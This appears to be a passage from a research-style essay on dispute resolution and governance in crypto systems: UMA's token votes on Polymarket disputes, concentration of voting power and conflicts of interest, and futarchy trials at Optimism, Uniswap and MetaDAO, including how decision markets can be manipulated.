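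Voters can answer "yes", "no", "unknown" or "too early". "Unknown" splits the money evenly, and "too early" leaves the market open. According to the Polymarket Guide, an answer wins only if at least five million tokens back it and those tokens make up more than 65% of the staked tokens.

Anyone who stakes UMA tokens can vote on any dispute, and each token counts equally. UMA's *DVM 2.0* explains that people who vote for the losing answer, or don't vote, lose tokens to those who vote for the winning one. In a guide for voters, UMA says the correct vote is "what the consensus of voters chose".

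Most of a voter's income doesn't depend on voting correctly. UMA's *DVM 2.0 FAQ* gives the current rate as 0.155 new tokens a second, or about 4.9 million a year, shared among stakers in proportion to their holdings. A proposal on Goverland, a website for voting on proposals, estimated that the cut to this rate would lower stakers' annual return from 26.3% to 22.6%. At the lower rate, someone who stakes 10,000 tokens would receive about 2,260 tokens a year before any fines or winnings, however badly they vote. The proposal included a promise to reverse the cut if the number of people voting fell by more than a fifth.

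### What the records show

In *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, Nechepurenko (2026) counted 159,447 proposed answers on Polymarket up to the end of November 2025 and only 1,604 challenges, or 1%. Unchallenged answers usually became final within minutes of the deadline for objections. On the newer versions of the system, a replacement proposal typically arrived within an hour of a first challenge. When somebody challenged the replacement too, the median time to a settlement was between 2.8 and 3.7 days.

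When voters do have to rule, the commonest question is whether it is time to settle the bet. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, classified 3,323 UMA votes from before June 2026:

| Ruling | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Too early | 1,792 | 54% |
| Yes | 823 | 25% |
| No | 640 | 19% |
| Unknown | 68 | 2% |

UMA's record includes many easy cases, because voters can usually check within a few minutes whether a proposer answered before the deadline. Such a proposer may just have been hasty. UMA voters were about as reluctant to choose "unknown" as Kleros jurors are to refuse to arbitrate, perhaps because each voter or juror expects the others to pick a side.

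Turnout looks high when measured in tokens, but a few people hold most of them. Before UMA introduced staking in its present form, voters used 18 to 20 million tokens in an average vote, and the figures in the Goverland proposal imply that people now stake about 21.6 million. *SoK* (2025), a survey of blockchain prediction markets, found that the five largest wallets controlled 45.6% of votes and the 13 largest more than 65%, enough to pass a ruling by themselves. *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) reports a later *Wall Street Journal* finding that the ten largest held more than half of the voting power in most disputes. One person can own several wallets, so the true concentration may be higher.

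Few studies check these rulings against an independent standard. Nechepurenko found that 99.9% of first proposals in one group of markets in November 2025 matched the final answer. This match rate doesn't show that the proposals were accurate, because an unchallenged proposal becomes the final answer.

Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, came closer to an outside check. They used five AI models to decide 259 disputed markets that had since settled, giving them only information from before UMA's decision. They ran each model three times on every case and took its most common answer. The models' answers matched UMA's in 71% to 90% of cases. DeepSeek V3.1 had the highest rate and a version of GPT-4o with web search had the lowest.

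The models and UMA's voters could agree because they made the same mistake, and the models may have read the arguments of the side that went on to win. Even the best model disagreed with UMA in 27 cases. Wen and colleagues treated UMA's ruling as correct in all of them, so we don't know how often the model was right. A panel of arbitrators who hadn't seen the rulings could settle that in a few weeks.

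### A deal that nobody had signed

Some rulings look wrong even without a systematic study. In March 2025, people had traded about $7 million in a Polymarket market on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April. Somebody proposed resolving the market as yes, although the two countries had reached no agreement that met its rules. Somebody else objected, but UMA's voters approved the proposal. Liu and colleagues treat this as an oracle failure because public evidence showed that the market should have stayed open.

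According to Schuh, one actor held about 25% of UMA's voting power and changed the result. Polymarket called it an unprecedented attack by a large token holder, according to a report in The Block that Liu and colleagues cite. But 25% is well short of 65%, so many other voters must have voted the same way. Some may have misread the rules or had bets of their own. Others may have voted for the side they expected to win, as the theory of majority rewards predicts. *SoK* suggests that voters may be afraid to vote for the truth if large holders have visibly backed a false answer early.

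A random draw would have made this harder. Someone with 25% of the stake in a Kleros court would have about a 16% chance of winning at least two of three seats. Their chance of a majority would be 7% on a panel of seven and under 2% on a panel of 15. But someone with more than half of the stake would gain from each appeal, so Kleros also lets users abandon a captured court by forking the token.

Buying a false ruling can be very profitable. Once everyone knows how an event turned out, contracts on the wrong answer might sell for two cents each. An attacker could buy a million of them for $20,000 and receive $1 million if the vote goes the wrong way. UMA fines only those who lose the vote, so an attacker who wins keeps the stake and collects fines from those who voted for the right answer. The main deterrent is that the tokens might fall in value once people stop trusting the oracle.

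Liu and colleagues studied 3,029 disputed markets, comparing the money that depended on each answer with the value of the tokens needed to control the vote. In 24 markets, the money that depended on the answer was greater. An attacker's possible gain was smaller than they estimated, because no single attacker could have owned every losing contract. Even so, a false ruling would have cost bettors most in those 24 markets.

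They propose that anyone who thinks a vote went wrong could post a bond and appeal to a trusted reviewer. The reviewer could confiscate the stakes of those who voted for a false answer and use them to compensate bettors. Before each vote, the system would check that voters had staked enough to make cheating unprofitable. In their simulations, rewards of $120 or less would attract enough voters in 99% of the markets that passed this check, if studying a dispute cost each voter about $1 of time. Rewards can be this low partly because one or two large holders can often supply all the stake a market needs. The plan therefore relies on a few rich voters and on a reviewer whom everyone trusts, although Polymarket's bettors were not supposed to need such a reviewer.

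### A jacket that might have been a suit

A reviewer would have helped less with Polymarket's best-known dispute, which was over whether Volodymyr Zelensky, the president of Ukraine, would wear a suit before July 2025. Zelensky came to a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. Some bettors called that a suit, and others said it wasn't one because the pieces didn't match or because he wore no tie. People proposed both answers and challenged both, and UMA's voters ruled no.

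Wen and colleagues report that people traded more than $200 million on this market, over a fifth of the $972 million they found in all of Polymarket's disputed markets up to October 2025. Bettors who had expected a yes complained that a few large holders had imposed a subjective view. Hart Lambur, a co-founder of UMA, denied that anyone had manipulated the vote.

The minerals ruling contradicted the evidence, but in the suit dispute everyone had seen the same photographs and disagreed about what "suit" meant. Liu and colleagues point out that fining people for a wrong answer makes little sense when the question has no single right one. UMA still took tokens from voters who thought the jacket and trousers were a suit, because the majority disagreed. A larger stake would not have helped them work out what the word meant.

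Other disputes have followed the same pattern. Strategy, a company that holds a large amount of bitcoin, sold some in May 2026, before a market's deadline, but didn't announce the sale until after it. Voters ruled that the sale didn't count, and traders sued Polymarket in July. That month, *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) reported on a lawsuit alleging that Polymarket's way of deciding the truth is open to manipulation. In June, a $345 million market on peace with Iran was stalled because an interim agreement might not be "permanent" (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*).

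Polymarket can publish clarifications after trading begins, provided they don't change the question's basic intent. Nechepurenko counted 1,549 official clarifications, covering 1,350 markets. More than four in five came while a market was waiting for its first proposed answer. By then people may already have bet on their own reading of the rules, so a late clarification can decide who wins.

Better drafting would presumably prevent some disputes, but they may be hard to predict from the rules. Wen and colleagues also gave four AI models the rules of 1,098 markets, half of which had later led to a dispute, and asked them to identify which ones had. The best model was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers conclude that disputes arise mostly from what happens after people write the rules, such as conflicting news reports. The models, all from 2025 or earlier,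 may also have missed flaws that a good contract lawyer would have caught.

### Voters with a bet on the result

The third complaint is that some voters rule on their own bets. At least 60% of active UMA voters have direct links to Polymarket accounts, according to the *Wall Street Journal* analysis that Chepkova describes. In about one in five disputes, at least one voter had money on the outcome.

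These voters have two stakes that can give them conflicting incentives. Suppose a wrong vote costs a large holder $50 in tokens, but the holder would be $10,000 better off if the ruling is yes. If that vote has a 1% chance of deciding the result, voting yes is worth $100 on average, twice the fine. UMA bases its fines on how many tokens a voter has staked, regardless of how much money depends on the ruling.

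In May 2026, a group of voters called UMA.rocks expelled a prominent member known as Scout over allegations of market manipulation. Scout admitted to voting on markets while holding bets in them and told the newspaper that the alternative was "morons with no conflict of interest". This is a crude version of the argument that stakes select well-informed people, since someone who has bet on a minerals deal has probably read the market's rules and followed the talks.

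The newspaper's figures don't show how much harm this does. A dispute counts towards the "one in five" even if only one voter had a small bet on it, and that voter may have voted against their own interest or not affected the ruling. Researchers could use public records to check whether voters with bets support the outcome they bet on more often than other voters do, and how many rulings would change without their votes. For now, the minerals case is better evidence of a wrong majority than of a conflict of interest, because the sources don't show what the large holder had bet.

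### Changes since 2025

The first big change came in August 2025, when UMA limited who could propose answers for Polymarket, though anyone could still object to them. Catenaa's *UMA to Limit Polymarket Resolution Proposals to Whitelisted Users to Reduce Disputes* (2025) puts the first list of approved proposers at 37 addresses.

Disputes were rarer on the new system. By Nechepurenko's count, people challenged 0.26% of its proposals up to November 2025, compared with 0.8% to 2.6% on the three versions Polymarket had used just before it. Approved proposers may have been more careful about deadlines, but the new system also handled different markets in different months, so the list may not explain the whole difference. The new system also concentrated proposing. A single address made 66% of its proposals in September 2025 and 45% in November.

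The total number of disputes kept growing as the platform grew. By mid-May 2026, more than 1,150 markets had gone to arbitration that year, more than in all of 2025. At that rate, UMA would handle about as many disputes every five months as Kleros has in seven years.

Polymarket's founder, Shayne Coplan, has called the current process "messy" and promised improvements. *Polymarket Tests Protocol V2 for More Complex Prediction Markets* (Smith, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the company was testing a new version of its software that can use different oracles. OpenZeppelin's *UMA OOReporter Audit* describes a new UMA component for this version, with bonds and challenge periods that can vary by market. A large market could then require a bond of more than $750 to propose an answer. Polymarket also plans its own token, which might replace UMA's in disputes, according to The Paypers' *Polymarket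 overhauls exchange infrastructure, launches USDC-backed Polymarket USD token*.

These changes mostly concern who may propose an answer and how much they stake. They should reduce premature proposals, which cause most of the votes. But large token holders could still vote on their own bets. A new token would prevent this only if different people owned it or the rules barred people from voting on questions they had bet on.

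### Compared with an appointed arbitrator

Kalshi, a regulated American exchange, decides disputes itself. Polymarket handed that job to UMA in 2022, which Chepkova says strengthened Polymarket's argument that it was a decentralised system outside the American regulator's reach. So Polymarket had a regulatory reason to choose UMA's token holders, whether or not they judge well.

There seems to be no comparison of the two methods on the same disputes, and there is none with unpaid volunteers either. The closest evidence on volunteers comes from the studies Nichols cited, in which ordinary users matched experts. But those users were checking news stories, not deciding whether a contract's wording covered an unexpected event.

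UMA takes three or four days to settle a dispute after a second challenge, which is respectable when the dispute is over millions of dollars. Schuh expects a simple case in the new court to take about four days too and to cost $15 for three jurors, but these figures come from a worked example, not measurements. An exchange's own staff could presumably read the rules and decide within a day.

UMA's costs are harder to see because token holders pay them through the creation of new tokens. If disputes continue at the pace of early 2026, the 4.9 million tokens created each year will come to about 1,600 per dispute. Paying five people $12 an hour to study a case for 20 minutes would cost $20 in total. They might judge as well as the token holders do, but bettors would have to trust whoever hired them. The new tokens pay for a system meant to avoid relying on a single company's word, though the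 minerals ruling suggests that it hasn't always done so.

For a $6,000 roof, the cooperative and the roofer probably need only one surveyor they both trust. The surveyor would inspect the roof in person, while jurors in either system would see photographs of it.

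## Trials in blockchain organisations: token votes, councils and markets

UMA's voters rule on past events, but blockchain groups also have to decide what to do next, such as which projects to fund. Many organise themselves as decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which manage their funds and apply their rules through blockchain programs. Members usually decide by vote, with one vote for each token they hold.

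Token voters already have a stake in the outcome, because their tokens lose value if the organisation wastes money. But nobody fines them for a bad vote, and those who opposed a bad decision lose as much per token as those who supported it. Suppose a DAO whose tokens are worth $100 million considers paying $1 million for a marketing campaign that would achieve nothing. Someone with $10,000 of tokens would lose about $100 if it went ahead, whichever way they voted, so they have little reason to read the proposal. Someone with a tenth of the tokens would lose $100,000 and would probably read it. But if that person owns the marketing company, they collect $1 million and bear only a tenth of the cost.

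Turnout is low, as Downs would expect. Walsh (2025), in *Uniswap Foundation Ecosystem Update*, reports that the DAO behind Uniswap, a large crypto exchange, adopted a new legal form with 53 million votes. That is about 5% of the billion tokens Uniswap had issued, although some of the rest sat in the DAO's own treasury. According to Galaxy's *The State of Onchain Futarchy*, proposals at Uniswap and the lending service Aave drew just over 600 votes on average in 2024, and the average vote was backed by tokens worth more than $450,000.

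Concentrated voting power doesn't always change the result. In 2022, Robin Fritsch, Marino Müller and Roger Wattenhofer studied three DAOs, including Uniswap's, and found that a few addresses held most of the voting power but rarely overturned what smaller voters wanted. Large and small holders do sometimes disagree. In March 2025, when the operators of the Solana blockchain voted on whether to create fewer new tokens, large operators were more likely to vote yes than small ones. Operators earn part of their income in new tokens, and small ones may have less income from other sources. All of them had a stake in Solana's future, but they didn't all have the same incentive in this vote.

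Token holders may also have less at stake than they appear to. Galaxy, a crypto investment firm, points out that a separate company often owns a project's assets and owes its duties to its shareholders. Token holders then have no claim on the profits.

Small token holders can delegate their votes to someone with time to study the proposals. This saves thousands of people from doing the same reading, but the delegate may own few tokens and have little to lose. ENS, a DAO that manages readable names for blockchain addresses, set aside up to 90,000 of its tokens for a three-month pilot that pays active delegates and the people who delegate to them. The pilot should raise turnout, but the payment is the same however delegates vote, so it doesn't give anyone a reason to vote well.

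Some investors have turned against token voting. Ali Yahya of Andreessen Horowitz concluded after ten years of DAOs that "direct democracy is a bad idea" (quoted in Weiss, 2026, *Crypto's most controversial governance idea is making a comeback*).

### Making voters pay for bad votes

In 2021, Buterin proposed making voters individually liable for ruinous decisions. If token holders pushed one through, other users could fork the blockchain and, in their copy, destroy only the tokens used to vote for it. His precedent was Hive, a 2020 copy of the Steem blockchain whose makers left out the tokens of the investor who had taken over Steem.

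This might deter theft, which nearly all users would recognise, but it works poorly for ordinary decisions. Suppose a proposal would raise the value of a DAO's tokens by 1%, but has a 2% chance of going so badly that users later punish its supporters. Someone with $10,000 of tokens gains $100 if it passes, even if they abstained. Voting for it puts the whole $10,000 at risk, an expected loss of $200. A sensible holder would leave the vote to others, and a useful proposal could fail. Users would also have to judge whether the voters had been careless or just unlucky.

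DAOstack, a platform that several DAOs used from 2019, attached stakes to predictions of the vote instead. A proposal normally needed the support of more than half of all voting power, which is hard to reach when few people vote. But anyone could stake tokens on whether a proposal would pass, and a proposal with enough staked in its favour needed only a majority of the votes cast. In a DAO with 1,000 votes, a proposal with 50 votes for and 30 against would pass only if enough had been staked in its favour. Stakers who predicted the result correctly shared the stakes of those who didn't.

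This can direct attention to proposals worth reading, and it makes spam expensive. But stakers profit by predicting how others will vote, so someone who thinks a proposal is popular but useless still has a financial reason to back it. As with majority rewards, what stakers gain or lose doesn't depend on what the proposal achieves.

### Optimism's market and its council

A decision market is meant to close that gap. Traders forecast a chosen measure under each option, and the group adopts the option with the best forecast. Optimism, which develops software for a family of connected blockchains, tried this in a 2025 grant contest run with the start-up Butter. Traders forecast which projects would attract the most new deposits if each received 100,000 of Optimism's tokens.

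Forecasters started with a small number of play tokens. Newcomers received 50, and people with a record in Optimism's government received more because they were assumed to know more. Forecasters bought "up" tokens in a project if they thought its forecast was too low and "down" tokens if they thought it was too high. When it announced the contest, Optimism said there would be "no real loss to users", though the best forecasters would win rewards.

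Optimism's existing grants council ranked the same 22 projects. Each side's top five counted as its picks, and the organisers compared how much deposits grew over 84 days from 20 March. Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* gives the rankings:

| Project | Market's rank | Council's rank |
|---|---|---|
| Rocket Pool | 1 | 2 |
| SuperForm | 2 | 3 |
| Balancer & Beets | 3 | 6 |
| Avantis | 4 | Below 10 |
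| Polynomial | 5 | Below 10 |
| Extra Finance | 7 | 1 |
| Reservoir | 8 | 5 |
| Gyroscope | 10 | 4 |

Deposits in the market's five picks grew by about $32.5 million more than deposits in the council's five. Most of the difference came from Balancer & Beets, which missed the council's top five by a single point. If one council member had scored it slightly higher, the difference might have been small. The two lists shared two projects, so the result depends on only three projects from each. The market's picks included the two projects that grew most, but also the worst performer on either list.

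The forecasts were very poor. Traders expected deposits in the five winners to rise by $239 million in total, and a council member put the actual rise at about $31 million. Both the market and the council rated Rocket Pool highly, yet its deposits on Optimism's blockchains stayed at zero. Forecasters seem to have confused deposits in Rocket Pool with deposits of the token it issues in other projects.

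Optimism suggests that forecasts were too high because forecasters used play money and had nothing to lose. It recommends using real money next time, which would also make fake accounts expensive. The organisers removed 4,122 suspected bots. Of the 430 forecasters left, nearly nine in ten had never taken part in Optimism's decisions before.

The lack of a stake can't be the whole explanation, because play-money markets elsewhere have forecast about as well as cash markets. Another likely cause, which Optimism mentions, is that the software started each market with 50 million play tokens, and forecasters may have treated that number as a hint. The market's top ten forecasts were all between $37 million and $59 million. Some traders may also have pushed up a project's forecast to win it a grant. Overestimating every project by the same amount would do no harm, since only the ranking matters.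 But the fifth and sixth projects both had forecasts of about $41.2 million, so the last grant depended on a difference far smaller than the forecasting errors.

A council member objected that the comparison was unfair because the council's strength is examining detailed plans, and here it saw little more than "names on a spreadsheet". The member left some choices blank and thought a random draw would have made a better control group. The organisers replied that the council had been free to collect applications as it usually did, and that the Optimism Foundation had advised it to do so. But if the council did less work than usual, even by its own choice, the trial can't show how a market compares with a council doing its normal job.

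### Did the grants do anything?

The projects that will grow most are not necessarily the ones a grant will help most. Suppose one project will gain $40 million in deposits with or without the money, while another will gain $15 million with it and $5 million without. A market on total growth would rank the first higher, but the grant would add nothing there and $10 million at the second.

In a follow-up to its *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis*, Optimism compared projects just above and just below the market's cut-off. The funded projects seemed to grow more, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once Optimism allowed for how fast each project had already been growing. The market may therefore have rewarded projects for growth that would have happened anyway.

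However, the analysis was poorly suited to detecting an effect. It treats the 17 projects outside the market's top five as unfunded, but the published rankings show that five of them received the same grant from the council, including Silo, the project just below the cut-off. The grants could have helped every recipient and still made little difference to this comparison.

### The same idea with real money

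The Uniswap Foundation ran the real-money trial. *Futarchy Meets Governance* (Koen, 2025) announced the two trials together in January 2025. Comparing them might have shown what a stake adds, but they ended up differing in almost everything else as well.

According to *Conditional Funding Markets Launch for Unichain Lending Protocols* (Geer, 2025), traders deposited digital dollars and bet for four days on which of four lending services would hold the most deposits a month later on Unichain, Uniswap's own blockchain. The winning service would receive $100,000. *Winner of Unichain growth CFM 1* (2025) records that Morpho won on 11 July.

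The forecasts were much closer than in Optimism's contest. In a recorded conversation, *RAC FM Chatting CFMs on Unichain wif Bryan & Kyle* (2025), AlphaGrowth, a firm that had helped a rival bidder, put Morpho's forecast at about $186 million and the result at about $250 million. Walsh gives the result as $207 million. Morpho's application, which Liam posted, listed $128 million of deposits on Unichain at the start. Traders therefore expected deposits to rise by about $58 million, and they rose by about $79 million on Walsh's figure or about $122 million on AlphaGrowth's.

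That is an underestimate of a quarter to a half, compared with an overestimate of nearly eight times in the play-money trial. The stake may have helped, but these traders had to forecast only one month ahead, for four projects whose applications they could read. The trial also had no council to compare them with. Only about 28 people traded, and an AlphaGrowth team member who finished second in profits thought that was far too few for a crowd to be wise.

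The market was also small compared with the $100,000 grant. Walsh reports $70,000 of trading in total, so a bidder could afford to lose a lot of money on bets that won it the grant. AlphaGrowth said that Morpho bet on itself and that another bidder, Euler, chose not to. Such a bet could be useful, because the bidder then loses money if it fails to deliver, but it could also just be a cheap way to buy the grant.

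AlphaGrowth described a subtler trick. By its account, each bidder had two markets, one forecasting its deposits with the grant and one without, and the grant went to the bidder with the largest gap between the two forecasts. AlphaGrowth's speaker believed that someone at Morpho had pushed the first forecast up and the second down. Pushing down the second would have cost nothing if it worked, because bets on Morpho's deposits without a grant were void once Morpho won. This is a rival's suspicion, and Geer describes a simpler rule under which the highest forecast wins. Still, the trick would be possible in any market that compares forecasts with and without a decision.

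The result also doesn't show what the grant achieved, because Uniswap was already spending heavily to attract deposits to the whole blockchain. CryptoRank puts the cost of that campaign at more than $21 million and reports that Unichain's deposits later fell 86% from their peak. A market is only as useful as the measure its traders forecast, which here was how much money would arrive for a month. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) warns that a handful of people may decide details such as the choice of measure, even when a DAO has voted to use a market.

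Uniswap's foundation planned a second round for August 2025 with two grants of $400,000. That would have been a more serious test, but Walsh's update gives results only for the first round.

### MetaDAO's binding decisions

MetaDAO, a platform on Solana, has used markets to make binding decisions since November 2023. For each proposal, people trade the DAO's token in two markets. Trades in the "pass" market take effect only if the proposal passes, and trades in the "fail" market only if it fails. Bankless describes a rule under which a proposal passes if its average pass price is at least 3% above its average fail price. For example, if the average fail price is $1.00, the average pass price must be at least $1.03.

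Suppose Ruth thinks a proposal would make the token worth $1.10. She buys at $1.04 in the pass market, and if the proposal fails, she gets her money back. If it passes and the token later falls to 90 cents, she loses 14 cents per token. Her loss depends on the token's market price, which also moves with the rest of the crypto market, and nobody checks whether the proposal worked.

By early March 2025, Galaxy had counted 62 such decisions in nine DAOs. Since May 2024, people had traded $2.26 million on them, or about $54,000 per decision. Some later decisions attracted much more trading. When two venture capital firms offered to buy $6 million of MetaDAO's own tokens at a discount of roughly 30%, traders rejected the deal after more than $878,800 of trading, according to The Defiant's *MetaDAO Community Votes Against VC Discount in $6M OTC Deal*.

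The markets have also overruled managers. In March 2024, MetaDAO destroyed 970,000 of the 990,000 tokens in its treasury after a market approved the proposal, although Bankless says the team had been against destroying tokens. Two years later, holders of Ranger Finance's token accused the project of overstating its revenue and proposed closing it. SolanaFloor reports that the market approved the closure after three days, and that MetaDAO removed $5.04 million from the project's treasury and trading pools to return to holders. Supporters saw this as proof that token holders could protect themselves from a bad team, while critics thought poorly informed traders had forced a wasteful closure.

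Pine Analytics, an investor who favours the token, says in the blog post *The Bull Case for $META* that requests for spending nearly always pass and that teams and markets usually agree. Attempts to buy tokens below the market price usually fail. When a token trades for less than the project's savings per token, a proposal to buy tokens back is almost sure to pass. If a token costs $1.00 and has $1.20 of savings behind it, paying out the savings would obviously raise its value. These markets seem good at protecting holders from an obviously bad price, which takes much less judgement than deciding whether a new product will succeed.

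Large holders can still dominate. Solana Compass describes a buyout of a project called Zinc, which a market approved at $0.15 a token. The group behind the buyout already owned so many tokens that other holders had little reason to fight it. A small committee can also override MetaDAO's markets. According to Blockworks' *Token Transparency*, it can cancel proposals and change the software if three of its members agree. *Systematizing DAO Governance* (2026), which compares 54 DAOs, treats such emergency powers as a layer of authority separate from voting and control of the agenda.

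Trading on the platform has fallen since its best months. Its revenue fell from $1.82 million in the last quarter of 2025 to $533,500 in the third quarter of 2026, according to DefiLlama. Most of that revenue comes from ordinary token trading, so it is a poor measure of how well the markets make decisions. To judge that, researchers would need to know what a vote or a council would have chosen, and what would have happened if the proposals that traders rejected had been adopted.

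### Profiting from the choice itself

Traders in a decision market choose what the group does, whereas traders in an ordinary prediction market usually can't change the event they bet on. This influence can make an honest forecast unprofitable, even for a trader who doesn't care which decision the group makes.

Suppose the cooperative has to choose between two solar installers, A and B. For each installer, it runs one of Hanson's logarithmic markets, with b at $100, on whether the bill will fall by a quarter if it hires that installer. It will hire the installer whose market has the higher price and call off the bets on the other. The market price is 78% for A and 50% for B. Ruth has studied both installers and believes the true chances are 80% for A and 75% for B.

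| What Ruth does | Installer hired | Ruth's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Moves A to 80% and B to 75% | A | $0.12 |
| Moves A to 74% and B to 75% | B | $13.08 |

If she bets honestly, the cooperative hires A and cancels her bets on B, the installer she knew most about. She earns far more by pushing A's price down, because the cooperative then hires B, the worse installer, and cancels her false bet on A. Another trader could correct A's price, but would earn only about $1.

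The temptation is greater for someone who gains from the decision. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, gives an example from a system like MetaDAO's, in which the pass price has to be 2% above the fail price. A consultant requests $1 million for work that the DAO doesn't need. The fail price is $1.00, and the token would be worth 98 cents if the proposal passed. To get it passed, the consultant has to hold the pass price at $1.02 by buying from everyone who sells, overpaying by 4 cents a token. If others sell 10 million tokens, the consultant loses $400,000 on them to win $1 million. If the proposal fails, the purchases are void and the consultant loses only the cost of submitting it.

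Hanson expects other traders to bet against manipulators, but here they would have to sell more than 25 million tokens to make the scheme unprofitable. That requires a lot of capital, and some holders would rather keep a slightly damaged token than sell it. A reader of the post who holds the Kleros court's token replied that people would sell more readily than its author assumed. After one such payment, this reader would expect others to follow, and so would sell for 5% to 10% less, even if the payment cost the organisation only 1% or 2%. That would help where holders think alike, but the author doubted that approving one bad proposal makes the next more likely to pass.

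### When the price reflects why the group acted

The other problem remains even if every trader is honest. Suppose solar panels would make no difference to the cooperative's electricity bill. The bill will be $80,000 if energy prices fall and $120,000 if they rise, and traders consider the two equally likely. The board has private information about which will happen. If prices are going to fall, the board will have money to spare and an 80% chance of buying the panels. If prices are going to rise, the chance is 20%.

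Traders who know this should forecast a bill of $88,000 if the board buys the panels and $112,000 if it doesn't. Both forecasts are right, since the board mostly buys panels when energy is about to get cheaper. But a member who compares the two forecasts would conclude that the panels save $24,000 a year, when they save nothing.

Hanson replies that this bias arises when the people deciding know something the traders don't. If the board publishes what it knows before the prices count towards the decision, or board members trade on it themselves, both forecasts move to $80,000 or both to $120,000, and the false saving disappears. This is a good answer for a board willing to share what it knows, though a company may have legal or commercial reasons to keep it private.

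Someone who wants a proposal to pass can also create the bias on purpose. In the forum post's example, a proposer asks for $600,000 for a campaign that may include joint advertising with a large exchange. The campaign is worth $1.2 million with the exchange and $100,000 without it. The chance of getting the exchange is 20%, so the plan loses $280,000 on average. But traders expect news about the exchange before the market closes, and they know the proposal will pass mostly if the news is good. They may therefore price the token as if the exchange had agreed, which could be enough to pass the plan. By the post's own account, these numbers overstate the effect, because the plan would sometimes pass without the exchange too.

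### Deciding some cases at random

The post borrows a remedy for both problems from the blogger Dynomight. The cooperative could draw lots after trading closes. Nine times in ten, it would follow the market and refund all the bets. One time in ten, it would pick one of the two installers by coin toss and settle the bets on that installer.

Ruth can no longer gain by pushing down the forecast for A, because her bets count only when a coin makes the choice. A false bet on A costs her money whenever the coin picks A. The bias from the board's private information disappears too, because a coin toss doesn't depend on energy prices. Traders would correctly forecast $100,000 with or without the panels.

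The remedy is expensive, though. Each of Ruth's markets now counts only one time in 20, so honest forecasts earn her 66 cents on average. To pay her about $13 for the same information, the cooperative would have to raise b from $100 to $2,000. If b stayed at $100, the installer could also manipulate the price more cheaply, because it would get its money back nine times in ten. One time in 20, the cooperative would hire the installer it believed to be worse. It might accept that for solar panels, and a DAO with hundreds of small grants could accept it more easily, but few groups would let a coin toss decide whether to close down.

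Random decisions also don't protect against threats. The post gives the example of a hypothetical trading firm that requests $500,000 for services worth $100,000 and promises to damage the DAO if it refuses. A believable threat makes the token worth more if the DAO pays, so accurate prices lead the DAO to give in. The post therefore calls for reviewers who can keep abusive or vague proposals out of the market, but acknowledges that those reviewers could block good proposals and let their own through.
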